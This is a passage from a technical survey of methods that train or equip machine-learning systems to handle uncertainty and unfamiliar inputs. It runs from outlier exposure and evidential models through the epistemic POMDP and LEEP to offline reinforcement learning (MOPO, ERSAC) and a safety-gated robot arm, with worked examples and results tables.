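It seems natural that spotting a tampered image should be easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a system classifies a clean image x correctly, and on every distorted version within distance ε it either gives the right answer or refuses. One can turn it into a classifier that never refuses and withstands distortions up to ε/2:

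1. Take a distorted image z that lies within ε/2 of x.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the system's answer for that image.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so it is at most ε from x. The system gives no wrong answers within ε of x, so its answer for that image is right.

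The search would take far too long to be practical, but it needs no additional training data. With unlimited computing time, therefore, allowing a classifier to refuse could at most double the size of the distortion it withstands. Tramèr used this result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which suggests that the evaluations had missed successful attacks. The proof doesn't rule out detection or show that any particular detector fails, but it is a reason to distrust large gains from refusal until somebody has tried hard to break the detectors.

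### Outlier exposure

Most unfamiliar images have no attacker behind them. A classifier for cats and dogs may simply receive a picture of a bridge. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *outlier exposure*, trained classifiers on a second collection of images that belong to none of the classes, and penalised confidence on them. The training loss is

average over familiar images of [−ln f_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ ln fₖ(x′)],

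where x′ is an outlier, fₖ(x′) is the probability the network gives class k, and λ now sets how much the outliers count. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second is smallest when all K classes get the same probability, which is also CCAT's target for a fully distorted image.

With ten classes, an even split on an outlier gives a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.30, while giving one class 91% and the other nine 1% each gives a penalty of about 4.15. The penalty is the same whichever class gets the 91%, since any answer would be wrong. Training on outliers therefore cannot teach the network to recognize a bridge, and any gain comes from fewer confident errors. The effect on accuracy for familiar images depends partly on λ, because a network that learns to lower its confidence on too many inputs will also lower it on some familiar images.

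Outlier exposure is unusually easy to compare with a run-time rule, because the highest class probability can be taken from both a classifier with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure, to see which better separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure detected outliers significantly better in experiments on both images and text. The experiments also showed a weakness in measuring unfamiliarity with generative models, which learn how probable each possible image is and should give low probabilities to images unlike their training data. State-of-the-art generative models trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 could give higher probabilities to the house numbers in SVHN than to the kinds of images they were trained on. Adding outliers to the training reduced the problem.

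It is harder to establish whether the benefit extends to new kinds of outlier. The method is useful only if it does, because nobody can collect examples of everything a classifier might be given. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their detectors recognised kinds of anomaly that were not in the training outliers, and that the choice of those outliers mattered. But the main source of outliers for the small-image experiments was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection so large that it is bound to contain many of the things a tester might choose. If the training outliers and the test outliers both include bedrooms, the network's results on bedrooms don't show whether it can recognise a new kind of outlier.

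Hendrycks and colleagues later released a cleaned set of 300,000 images. They removed images belonging to the CIFAR classes, which are supposed to be familiar, and images belonging to the classes of Places and LSUN, two collections of scenes that researchers use as test outliers. A good result with the cleaned set is better evidence of generalisation, at least for those scenes. It does not show how the classifier would handle an image far from every outlier in the set, or an outlier that an attacker has made to look familiar.

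### Models that output their own uncertainty

CCAT and outlier exposure both leave the network with a single set of class probabilities, which cannot distinguish a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog from an unfamiliar object. Evidential models try to output these two kinds of uncertainty separately. In a common version, the network assigns each of K classes an amount of evidence. The probability of a class is its evidence plus 1, divided by S, where S is the total evidence plus K. The epistemic uncertainty is K/S.

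With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10, every class gets 10%, and the uncertainty is 1. If the network has 90 units of evidence for "cat", S is 100, "cat" gets 91%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. If it has 45 units for "cat" and 45 for "dog", each gets 46%, but the uncertainty is still 0.1, so the output indicates high confidence that the picture is ambiguous.

Training labels show what is in a picture but not how much a network should know about it. Suppose a model has seen ten tosses of a bent coin, seven of them heads, and must output a spread of possible values for the chance of heads, p. Its loss is the squared error of each value on the tosses, averaged over the spread. The loss for a single value p is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, so a model that puts everything on 0.7 gets 0.21, while one that splits evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.22. The loss therefore favours complete certainty about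 p after only ten tosses, just as it would after ten thousand. Developers can add a penalty for claiming too much evidence, but the uncertainty the model reports then depends on the size of the penalty as well as on how much the model has seen.

Recent results support the worry. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in their paper on *probly*, a software package for adding uncertainty estimates to existing models. All the methods used the same type of network, a ResNet50, and the scores are averages over three runs.

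One test let each model decline to classify some images and measured its accuracy on the rest, across every refusal rate from none to nearly all. A single network with ordinary training was highly competitive. Only methods that used ensembles beat it, and two evidential models, EDL and PostNet, consistently did worse.

Another test mixed ImageNet pictures with images from elsewhere and checked whether the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ImageNet picture, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On images very unlike ImageNet's, which came from collections of textures and of plants and animals, ensembles scored clearly higher than the single network. So did CreRL, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead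 of one. EDL and PostNet were again among the worst.

Each network in a deep ensemble is trained in the ordinary way, so in this benchmark, measuring uncertainty after ordinary training worked better than training a network to report it. This is evidence against evidential models more than against uncertainty-aware training in general, because the methods differ in their signals as well as their training. The findings that Hofman and colleagues highlight do not cover CCAT or outlier exposure, so they are little evidence of how those methods would perform today. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the benchmark and one of the critiques of evidential models that it cites, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent.

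### Letting uncertainty choose the training data

The same benchmark also tested active learning, where uncertainty determines which data a model learns from. The model starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly receives labels for the unlabelled examples it is most uncertain about. On two tabular datasets, the models started with 1,000 labelled examples and received labels for 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. The reasoning behind KWIK suggests that epistemic uncertainty should be the best guide to which examples to label, because it reflects what the model could still learn.

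Total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, consistently gave better results than epistemic uncertainty alone. No method beat a plain network with margin sampling, which requests labels where the two most probable classes are closest in probability. Most methods did not even beat a plain network that requested labels at random. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where an extra label is especially useful. They also say the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of using it.

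On CIFAR-10, with nine rounds of requests, ensembles clearly beat the plain network with margin sampling. But they matched it even when they requested labels at random, so most of their advantage came from being better classifiers rather than from choosing better examples. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty was also smaller, perhaps because few CIFAR-10 pictures are truly ambiguous.

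## Agents trained to act well while unsure which environment they are in

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, an agent often gets another chance, and the result of its first attempt can reveal something about its situation. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this changes what training should teach. In their example, a robot that feeds otters must find the otter enclosure in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so using the map is the better strategy in all of them, and training favours it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows.

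The map of the new zoo shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden. But the robot cannot learn from its training maps how to read every new one, so it is still partly unsure where the otters are. Training on more zoos would reduce this uncertainty, but some would remain with any finite number of zoos.

### Cat, then dog

Suppose an agent sees a new picture and must guess what it shows until it is right. From its training, it gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%. Here are three strategies:

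- **Always guess "cat".** This takes one guess in 60% of cases and never ends in the other 40%.
- **Guess at random with fixed odds.** If the agent says "cat" with probability q every time, it needs 1/q guesses on average when the answer is "cat" and 1/(1 − q) when it is "dog". The overall average is 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q). This is smallest when the odds of the two guesses are √0.6 to √0.4, which makes q about 0.55. The average is then 0.6/0.55 + 0.4/0.45, or about 1.98 guesses.
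- **Guess "cat", then "dog".** The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses.

The agent has no reason to prefer the last strategy on the training pictures. Once it has learned their labels, its first guess is always right, so what it would do after a wrong guess never matters.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this game with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and deducted a point for each wrong guess. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label. The researchers compared it with one variant that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that tried labels in order of the probability a classifier gave them, starting with the highest. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both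 variants did better than the DQN agent on new ones.

The variant that worked down the list took its probabilities from a classifier with ordinary training, and a programmer added a run-time rule never to repeat a wrong guess. So the experiment shows that maximising reward on the training pictures can teach the wrong behaviour, but not that fixing it requires a different kind of training. The case for different training is stronger in a maze or a kitchen, where an equivalent rule is much harder to write.

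### A game with a hidden environment

Ghosh and colleagues define what the agent should learn instead through a practice game called the *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters, like a card game with hidden hands. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing an environment M, with its own rules and rewards, from P(M | D), the probability of each environment given the training data D. The agent then plays in M without seeing which environment it is.

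If J_M(π) is the expected reward of policy π in environment M, then

expected reward in use = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D).

The policy that does best in the practice game is therefore also the best one to deploy, on average. This holds only if the real environment comes from the distribution that the developers assumed before training.

A policy that is best in nearly every possible environment can still be a poor choice. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 in the rest. Always pressing is the best policy in that 99%, but its average reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per turn. An agent that pressed at random half the time would lose half as much on average, and one that never pressed would lose nothing.

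Another of their examples has two buttons. In environment A, the first button earns 1 point and the second loses 2. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. If A and B are equally likely, each button has an average reward of −0.5, so an agent that gets only one turn, or cannot remember earlier turns, should press neither. But the best action in each environment is to press the button that earns a point, so an agent that learned by copying the best actions would never see an example of pressing neither. The same could happen with asking for help or declining to answer, which are rarely the best choice for someone who already knows the situation.

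Developers often make agents less rigid with *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for keeping their actions varied. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can fail too, because it adds randomness without regard to what the agent is unsure about. For example, an agent might face ten left-or-right choices in a row, with the goal at either the far left or the far right. An agent that always went left would never reach a goal on the right. A good agent without memory picks a side at random and keeps going that way, so it succeeds on half its attempts. If it also had a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the nine later choices, it would succeed on about 19% of its attempts (0.5 × 0.9⁹).

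### LEEP

Nobody can list every environment that fits what a game-playing agent has seen. LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) uses different samples of the training levels as a rough substitute:

1. Draw several random samples of the training levels, with repeats allowed, so that each sample leaves some levels out.
2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
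3. Form a combined policy. For each action, take the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescale these numbers so they add up to 1.
4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.
5. After training, use the combined policy to play.

The loss for policy i is

ordinary loss + α · average of KL(πᵢ ‖ π_combined),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and α sets the size of the penalty.

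Suppose three policies give "left" a probability of 95% at a junction and a fourth gives "right" 95%. The highest probability for each direction is 95%, so the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. A simple average would choose "left" 72.5% of the time. LEEP therefore keeps an action available if even one policy strongly favours it. The combined policy acts consistently where the policies agree and tries different actions where they disagree.

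The uncertainty signal is the disagreement among the policies, which enters the loss as a penalty. The penalty reduces that disagreement, at least on the training levels, which might make it less useful for triggering a rule at run time.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. They chose four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between scores on training levels and new ones. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then faced the full range of levels. Averaged over five runs, LEEP with four policies scored significantly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it scored about the same, with less variation between runs. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of its initial random policy, a decline that LEEP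 avoided.

Neither more experience nor generic randomness explains the gain, because LEEP's four policies together played no more than the single PPO agent did, and that agent already received an entropy bonus. But LEEP did need four networks, each updated as many times as the PPO agent's single network.

An ensemble of policies trained without the penalty and mixed afterwards was the closest comparison with using uncertainty only at run time. In Maze and Heist, it did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. That is evidence for changing the training, but the two methods also combined their policies differently, which may explain some of LEEP's advantage. LEEP did worse when it averaged its policies instead of taking the highest probabilities.

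In these experiments, the shift from old to new levels was mild because the same generator produced both. The agents could not stop or ask for help, so the results concern keeping performance up rather than avoiding confident errors. LEEP's policies choose actions from the current screen alone. In the guessing game, such a policy could average 1.98 guesses but never 1.4, because it would not remember that it had already tried "cat".

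### Learning to avoid the unknown, or to seek it

Meta-training can produce agents that remember what they have tried and use it to work out which task they face. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that such agents came to act much like an ideal agent that weighs every possibility by its probability and maximises its average reward. In the guessing game, the ideal agent would guess "cat" and then "dog".

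*Beyond Bayes-optimality*, by a group mostly at DeepMind, explores how to train agents that do not simply apply the odds from training when the real odds are unknown. It uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, and *ambiguity*, where they are not. Betting on a roulette wheel involves risk, while betting on which party will hold the US presidency in six years involves ambiguity.

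Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments suggest that people do not handle ambiguity by simply assuming some odds. Suppose someone can draw from an urn with known contents or from one with an unknown mix of red and green marbles, and green wins. If they avoid the unknown urn because they expect mostly red, they should choose it when red wins instead. But people tend to avoid it in both cases, and no single guess about its contents explains that. In one model that does explain it, the person considers several sets of odds and judges each option by the set that is worst for that option.

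The experiments used urns of ten marbles. A green marble gave a reward of 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. The agent chose between an urn whose marbles were all the same colour and one with a mixture. A marble was then drawn from the chosen urn, and the agent received its reward.

To train agents that cared about risk, the researchers changed the probabilities of the draws. They multiplied the probability of each outcome by e^(βV), where V is the value the agent currently gives that outcome, and rescaled. Suppose an urn holds five green and five red marbles, and the agent values each marble at its reward. With β = −1, the chance of drawing green falls from 50% to about 12%, and the urn's average reward falls from 0 to −0.76. An urn of ten white marbles is unaffected because all its marbles have the same value. The agent therefore learns to expect less from mixed urns. With a positive β,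 it draws the better marbles more often and learns to gamble.

In tests, the agents always chose between the mixed urn and an urn of white marbles. Agents trained with β = −1 chose white most of the time, and agents with higher values of β took the mixed urn more often. The same pattern appeared when the agents could not see the contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws.

Training for ambiguity took two stages. First, 20 agents learned separately to choose between urns containing only white, green and red marbles. Then a further agent, the top policy, learned to make the final choice without seeing the marbles, using only the average and spread of the 20 agents' estimates for each urn. In this second stage, some urns also contained blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never seen. The researchers set the reward for blue at −1, 0, 1 or 2 in different runs.

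The test used yellow marbles, which were new to the 20 agents and to the top policy. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the 20 agents' estimates differed. A top policy that had lost points on blue avoided urns with many yellow marbles, while one that had gained points on blue preferred them. The top policy could not have recognised yellow, so it must have learned how to respond to the other agents' estimates. When the agents had to draw marbles to find out what the urns contained, they first checked the urn with marbles of a single colour and then showed the same preferences.

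The last experiment placed the marbles on a small grid that the agent had to move through. Agents with good experience of blue picked up more of the unfamiliar grey marbles, while those with bad experience picked up fewer. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey made the green ones harder to reach. In this experiment, the top policy received each agent's estimates separately and responded to unusual averages as well as to disagreement, so it is a less clean test of whether disagreement alone was enough.

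The ensemble had ordinary training in these experiments, and the uncertainty signal changed what the top policy learned to do. A programmer could instead have written a rule to choose the white urn whenever the 20 agents disagreed by more than some threshold, and that rule might have worked as well with yellow marbles. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* does not report this comparison. An advantage of training is that the agent learns its attitude to the unknown from experience, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether unfamiliar things are good or bad. But that experience can mislead the agent. If blue marbles are harmful and yellow ones valuable, it will still avoid the yellow ones.

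### When altered training data did better

The obvious alternative is to vary the training. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) compares the two approaches on a delivery problem. An agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, collects items that appear at random and carries them to a fixed target. It earns 15 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each move. An item disappears after ten steps if the agent has not reached it. The agent trains with one pattern of where items tend to appear and is then tested on eleven others.

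The risk-sensitive method aims for a high reward that does not vary much. For a total reward R, it maximises

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)], which is roughly E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] when β is close to zero.

A negative β therefore penalises variation. The researchers compared this penalty with standard training, an entropy bonus, and altered data in which they moved some training items to random cells.

They measured each agent's improvement over a simple rule that goes for the most profitable item within reach. Suppose that under a new pattern this rule earns 100 points and an agent trained on that pattern earns 110. If an agent trained on the old pattern earns 102 under the new one, it has kept 20% of the achievable gain.

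| Training | Share of the achievable gain kept under new patterns | Performance on the original pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | – |
| Risk-sensitive | Up to 53% | Better than standard |
| Entropy bonus | Up to 60% | Worse as the bonus grows |
| Altered data | About 60–80%, with at least 40% of items moved | Better with few items moved, worse with many |

In this experiment, training on altered data best maintained performance when conditions changed. Enders and colleagues argue that this approach requires a simulator that developers can change and enough knowledge of the problem to make useful changes, while their risk-sensitive method requires neither. The risk-sensitive method also did better than altered data on the original pattern, and it beat the entropy bonus overall if performance on that pattern counted for at least 37% of the combined score.

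There is also a reason to think we can learn little about LEEP from this comparison. Risk-sensitive training penalises variation in reward, whether it comes from chance or from ignorance, and it measures that variation only under the training pattern. An agent trained this way would treat a corner where items never appeared in training as reliably empty. LEEP instead uses disagreement among policies trained on different levels, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty. But Ghosh and colleagues did not compare LEEP with training on altered levels, so LEEP might have done worse too.

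*Domain randomisation* is the practice of varying features such as friction or textures during training. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it may work because it makes the agent act without knowing exactly which version of the environment it is in, much as the epistemic POMDP does. If so, the success of domain randomisation supports their account of the problem but not the need for an uncertainty signal, because a developer can vary the training without measuring what the agent is unsure of.

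### Things nobody thought to include

Varied training and LEEP both start from possibilities that somebody supplied. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that reinforcement learning leaves out the possibilities nobody supplied. Its usual mathematics assumes that the agent will be used in the environment it trained in. Meta-training relaxes this assumption only by replacing one environment with a distribution of tasks, which a researcher still has to specify. An agent can do perfectly in meta-training by working out which familiar kind of task it faces and applying a solution it already has, so it need not learn how to handle a kind that nobody anticipated. Methods for robust reinforcement learning usually assume particular amounts of noise or change, which don't account for a qualitative change such as a new kind of actor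 in the world.

The objection applies directly to the epistemic POMDP. If P(M | D) assigns the real environment a probability of zero, the best policy in the practice game may be useless or harmful. All of LEEP's samples come from the same 200 levels, so none contains a rule of the game that those levels lack. The tank learner without the "shape" hypothesis has the same problem, but here the agent also has to act.

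Lehman and colleagues argue that some uncertainty can't be expressed as a probability. They quote the economist Milton Friedman, who disagreed and held that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. They reply that prehistoric people could not have estimated when someone would invent the graphics processor, because they had no concept of a computer. An agent can always produce a probability for an unfamiliar input, but that probability may be meaningless.

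The yellow marbles partly answer this objection. Neither the ensemble nor the top policy had encountered yellow, yet the agent still treated it as unknown. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* describes ambiguity in similar terms, as awareness that the agent's whole set of models may be inadequate. Disagreement among the models can indicate this inadequacy even when none of them is right. However, the agent's observation format already included yellow, and a new colour is a very simple kind of surprise.

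Lehman and colleagues describe a harder case, a mushroom of an unknown species that combines features of several edible ones. Not eating it is wiser, but networks that learned from the edible species may all classify it as safe. The ensemble would then agree, and the top policy would have no signal to respond to.

Even with a reliable signal, an agent still has to work out how to respond. Lehman and colleagues note that the right response to something new depends heavily on the situation, while an attitude learned from blue marbles does not change with the situation. The DeepMind group suggests letting the top policy see the situation as well as the ensemble's estimates, but warns that the policy might then learn to ignore the estimates and fail when something really new appears. The group leaves that problem to future work.

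Some precautions help even when nobody has predicted what will go wrong. Lehman and colleagues give the example of carrying extra fuel on an aeroplane, which is a small waste on a normal flight but gives the pilot more options in many kinds of emergency. They look to evolution for more general methods, because it keeps producing varied organisms and the fragile ones die. But a developer could not test household robots that way outside a simulator, and in a simulator somebody again has to decide what can happen.

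## Robots and simulated agents trained to avoid what their data does not cover

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed record of another decision-maker's actions and cannot try anything itself. The record lists situations, the action taken in each, the reward, and what happened next. Developers use this approach where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in driving or medicine. It almost always involves distribution shift, because an agent that learns to act differently from whoever produced the record will reach situations the record does not cover.

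### Why the agent picks overestimated actions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate each action's value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, and train the agent to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose five actions are each worth 10, but the training data contains little about them, and the algorithm estimates their values as 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14. The agent picks the action estimated at 14, which is the one the algorithm overestimated most.

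An offline agent never corrects this estimate because it can't try the action and discover, as an agent that could act soon would, that it brings only 10. The error also spreads, because the algorithm estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next situation. Overestimating one action by 4 can therefore raise the estimates for the actions that lead to it.

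The usual remedy is to lower each estimate by an amount that depends on the uncertainty signal:

score = estimated value − λ × uncertainty,

where the weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 10 with a spread of 1, and action B has 12 with a spread of 5. With λ = 1, A wins by 9 to 7. With any λ below 0.5, B wins.

For a single choice like this, subtracting the same penalty at run time would give the same answer. The two methods differ in longer tasks. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors, and one leads to a room where the record covers none of the available actions. Training with the penalty lowers the value of entering that corridor, so the robot learns to take the other one. A robot with ordinary training may go to the room, and a run-time rule that checks only the next action would not flag the doubtful options there until the robot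 was already there.

### Penalties inside a learned simulator

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied the penalty to a simulator learned from the record. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the record to predict the next situation and the reward.
2. Start from a real situation in the record and let the policy act inside the model for a few steps.
3. Subtract λu(s, a) from each predicted reward, where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model is about action a in situation s.
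4. Train the policy on these imagined steps together with the real ones.

Without the third step, the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can leap across a room, the policy will learn to leap.

Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised reward a policy collects in the model is a lower bound on the reward it would collect in reality, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum. But the required λ can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each later step counts for 99% of the one before, the total reward from any situation is at most 100, and the general version of the proof sets λ at 0.99 × 100 = 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities would then subtract 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for one step. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimated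 the model's error with heuristics, and these estimates may be too low, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the agents they tested.

MOPO did better than earlier offline methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, and on two control tasks that required behaviour unlike anything in the recorded data. Some of the improvement came from the simulator, because a model-based method with no penalty already did much better than a standard method without a model. But MOPO also did better than the model-based methods without the penalty, which is evidence that the penalty helped.

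MOReL, a method from the same year, ends an imagined run as soon as uncertainty exceeds a threshold. MOPO's penalty is softer, so the policy can cross a short uncertain stretch if there is enough reward on the other side.

### Trusting the lowest estimate

SAC-N, from 2021, does not use a simulator. It trains N networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lowest estimate. If five networks estimate an action's value at 12, 11, 13, 12 and 4, SAC-N uses 4. When the networks agree, taking the lowest estimate reduces the action's value only slightly.

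Taking the minimum is another way of subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 100 about 2.5. Adding networks therefore increases caution, as raising λ does, but it also requires more computing.

In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) identify another weakness of SAC-N, which is that it takes the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one network values "left" at 10 and "right" at 2, and a second network values them the other way round. SAC-N values both at 2, although neither network does. Either network would value a policy of choosing each direction half the time at 6, but SAC-N would value it at 2.

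Their method, ERSAC, instead collects the plausible combinations of values into an *uncertainty set* and judges the policy by the worst combination in the set. SAC-N turns out to be the special case in which the set is a box that allows every action to take its lowest value at once. A tighter set, the convex hull, contains only the networks' own combinations and mixtures of them. The version that Chenreddy and Delage mainly use is an ellipsoid, for which the worst case is

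πᵀμ − Υ√(πᵀΣπ).

Here π lists the policy's probability of choosing each action, μ lists the average estimates, and Σ describes how the estimates vary together. The first term is the policy's estimated value and the square root is the spread of that value, so this is the original formula with Υ as the weight. In the left-or-right example, both averages are 6. With Υ = 1, always going left scores 6 − 4 = 2, while choosing each direction half the time scores 6 because the differences between the two networks' estimates cancel.

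Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of entries from the record.
2. For each next situation, collect many estimates of every action's value, and set Υ so that the ellipsoid covers 90% of them.
3. Compute the policy's worst-case value there, discount it and add the recorded reward, with a bonus for keeping actions varied. Move the value estimates for the recorded action towards this total.
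4. Adjust the policy to raise its own worst-case value.

The estimates can come from an ensemble or from an *Epinet*, a single network that takes an extra random input and so produces a different estimate each time. Chenreddy and Delage note that the basic loss can push all the estimates to the same number, which would erase the uncertainty signal. One part of the Epinet stays fixed during training, which helps keep the estimates varied where data is scarce.

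### How ERSAC performed

The experiments controlled how cautious the decision-makers who produced the records were. In one task, an operator decides each day whether to keep running a deteriorating machine or replace it. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long record contains little about worn machines. Other tasks were RiverSwim, in which the agent moves along a short chain of states, CartPole, in which it balances a pole, and LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft.

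The scores below are averages over records from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking decision-makers. A random policy scores 0 and a reference policy 100.

| Task | Entries in the record | SAC-N | Ellipsoid, ensemble | Ellipsoid, Epinet | Policy behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 90 | – | 93 |
| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 60 | – | 5 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
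| CartPole | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 | 89 |

The ellipsoid helped most when data was scarce, as one would expect if it represents epistemic uncertainty better. The Epinet was also faster, taking 0.10 seconds per training pass on LunarLander, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for the ellipsoid with an ensemble.

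The reason the ellipsoid did so much better on LunarLander is less clear. The convex hull also handles the actions together, but it scored only 74 with 1,000 entries. In the two smallest tasks, an ellipsoid covering 90% of the estimates usually did at least as well as one covering all of them. Chenreddy and Delage suggest that the 90% ellipsoid avoids excessive pessimism by leaving out stray networks, so some of the gain may come from a better level of caution. On the smallest records for CartPole and machine replacement, every method did worse than the policy that had produced the record, so simply imitating that policy might have been better.

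The results on five Atari video games are more mixed. The Epinet version beat SAC-N on all five, by 5 to 20 points, but CQL scored best on Breakout and Pong, and IQL scored best on Q*bert. CQL and IQL are offline methods that discourage actions missing from the data without estimating epistemic uncertainty. The Epinet version scored best on Seaquest and Hero, where it beat the better of these two methods by 2 points. On all five games, its score was within 5 points of the better of CQL and IQL, a gap within or about equal to the variation between the three training runs. So pessimism clearly helps offline agents, but these games give little reason to think that it has to come from an explicit uncertainty signal.

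None of these comparisons includes an agent that was trained normally and applies the penalty only when it acts. The tests also used the same games as the records, so they measure how well an agent copes with gaps in its data, not with changes to the game itself.

### A robot that recovers while it is still learning

An agent that learns by acting can collect the data it lacks, but it may break things in the process. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used epistemic uncertainty to interrupt a robot arm while it was learning to plug in a USB connector. They defined an unsafe event as one that required intervention, such as pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area of the motherboard.

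Before the arm acts, a separate network called the safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to an unsafe event. The critic is an evidential model, so it also outputs how much evidence supports its estimate. Its epistemic uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)), where ν is the strength of the evidence for the average and α and β describe the noise. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising ν from 1 to 10 lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.1.

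If the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer. Shithil and Liu had trained this policy on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm out of trouble. They set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. Once the proposed actions pass the check again, the arm returns to its task.

The gate works like a run-time rule, except that it operates during training. It does not change the task's reward or loss, but it does change the training data, because the arm learns from the actions it carries out.

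Each method had three separate training runs of three hours on the real arm, followed by 50 test attempts per run.

| Method | Success in the final test | Unsafe events per three-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Recovery triggered by risk, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery triggered by risk, SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery triggered by risk or uncertainty (SEVI) | 83% | 15 |

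The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same critic and recovery policy. Adding the uncertainty trigger halved unsafe events and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. In two simulated tasks, the trigger raised success by only 4 points, while unsafe events fell from 234 to 154 in one and from 360 to 310 in the other.

The reduction in unsafe events is good evidence that the signal made training safer. However, a gate with two triggers may also interrupt more often, so a comparison at equal rates of interruption would be stronger evidence. The higher success rate is harder to interpret because Shithil and Liu do not say whether the gate stayed on during the final test. If it did, some of the improvement may have come from recoveries during the test rather than from what the arm had learned.

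The critic also became less reliable when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. It still raised false alarms on only 9% of safe attempts, but it caught 57% of the unsafe ones, down from 82% in familiar conditions. An ensemble caught 43% in the changed conditions. Evidential models did badly in the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, so the critic's lead over the ensemble here suggests that their quality depends on the task. The critic's uncertainty about one kind of USB failure fell as it trained on more examples of that failure, as epistemic uncertainty should.

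### A margin fixed by the designer

A designer can also build in caution without measuring what the agent knows. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, trained agents to expect conditions worse than those they experienced. Whenever an agent estimates the value of what comes next, it subtracts

σ × (highest possible next value − lowest possible next value),

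where σ is a margin the designer chooses. If the next value could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.3, the agent subtracts 0.3. The deduction does not shrink as the agent gains experience, so a situation it has met a million times gets the same margin as one it has met once.

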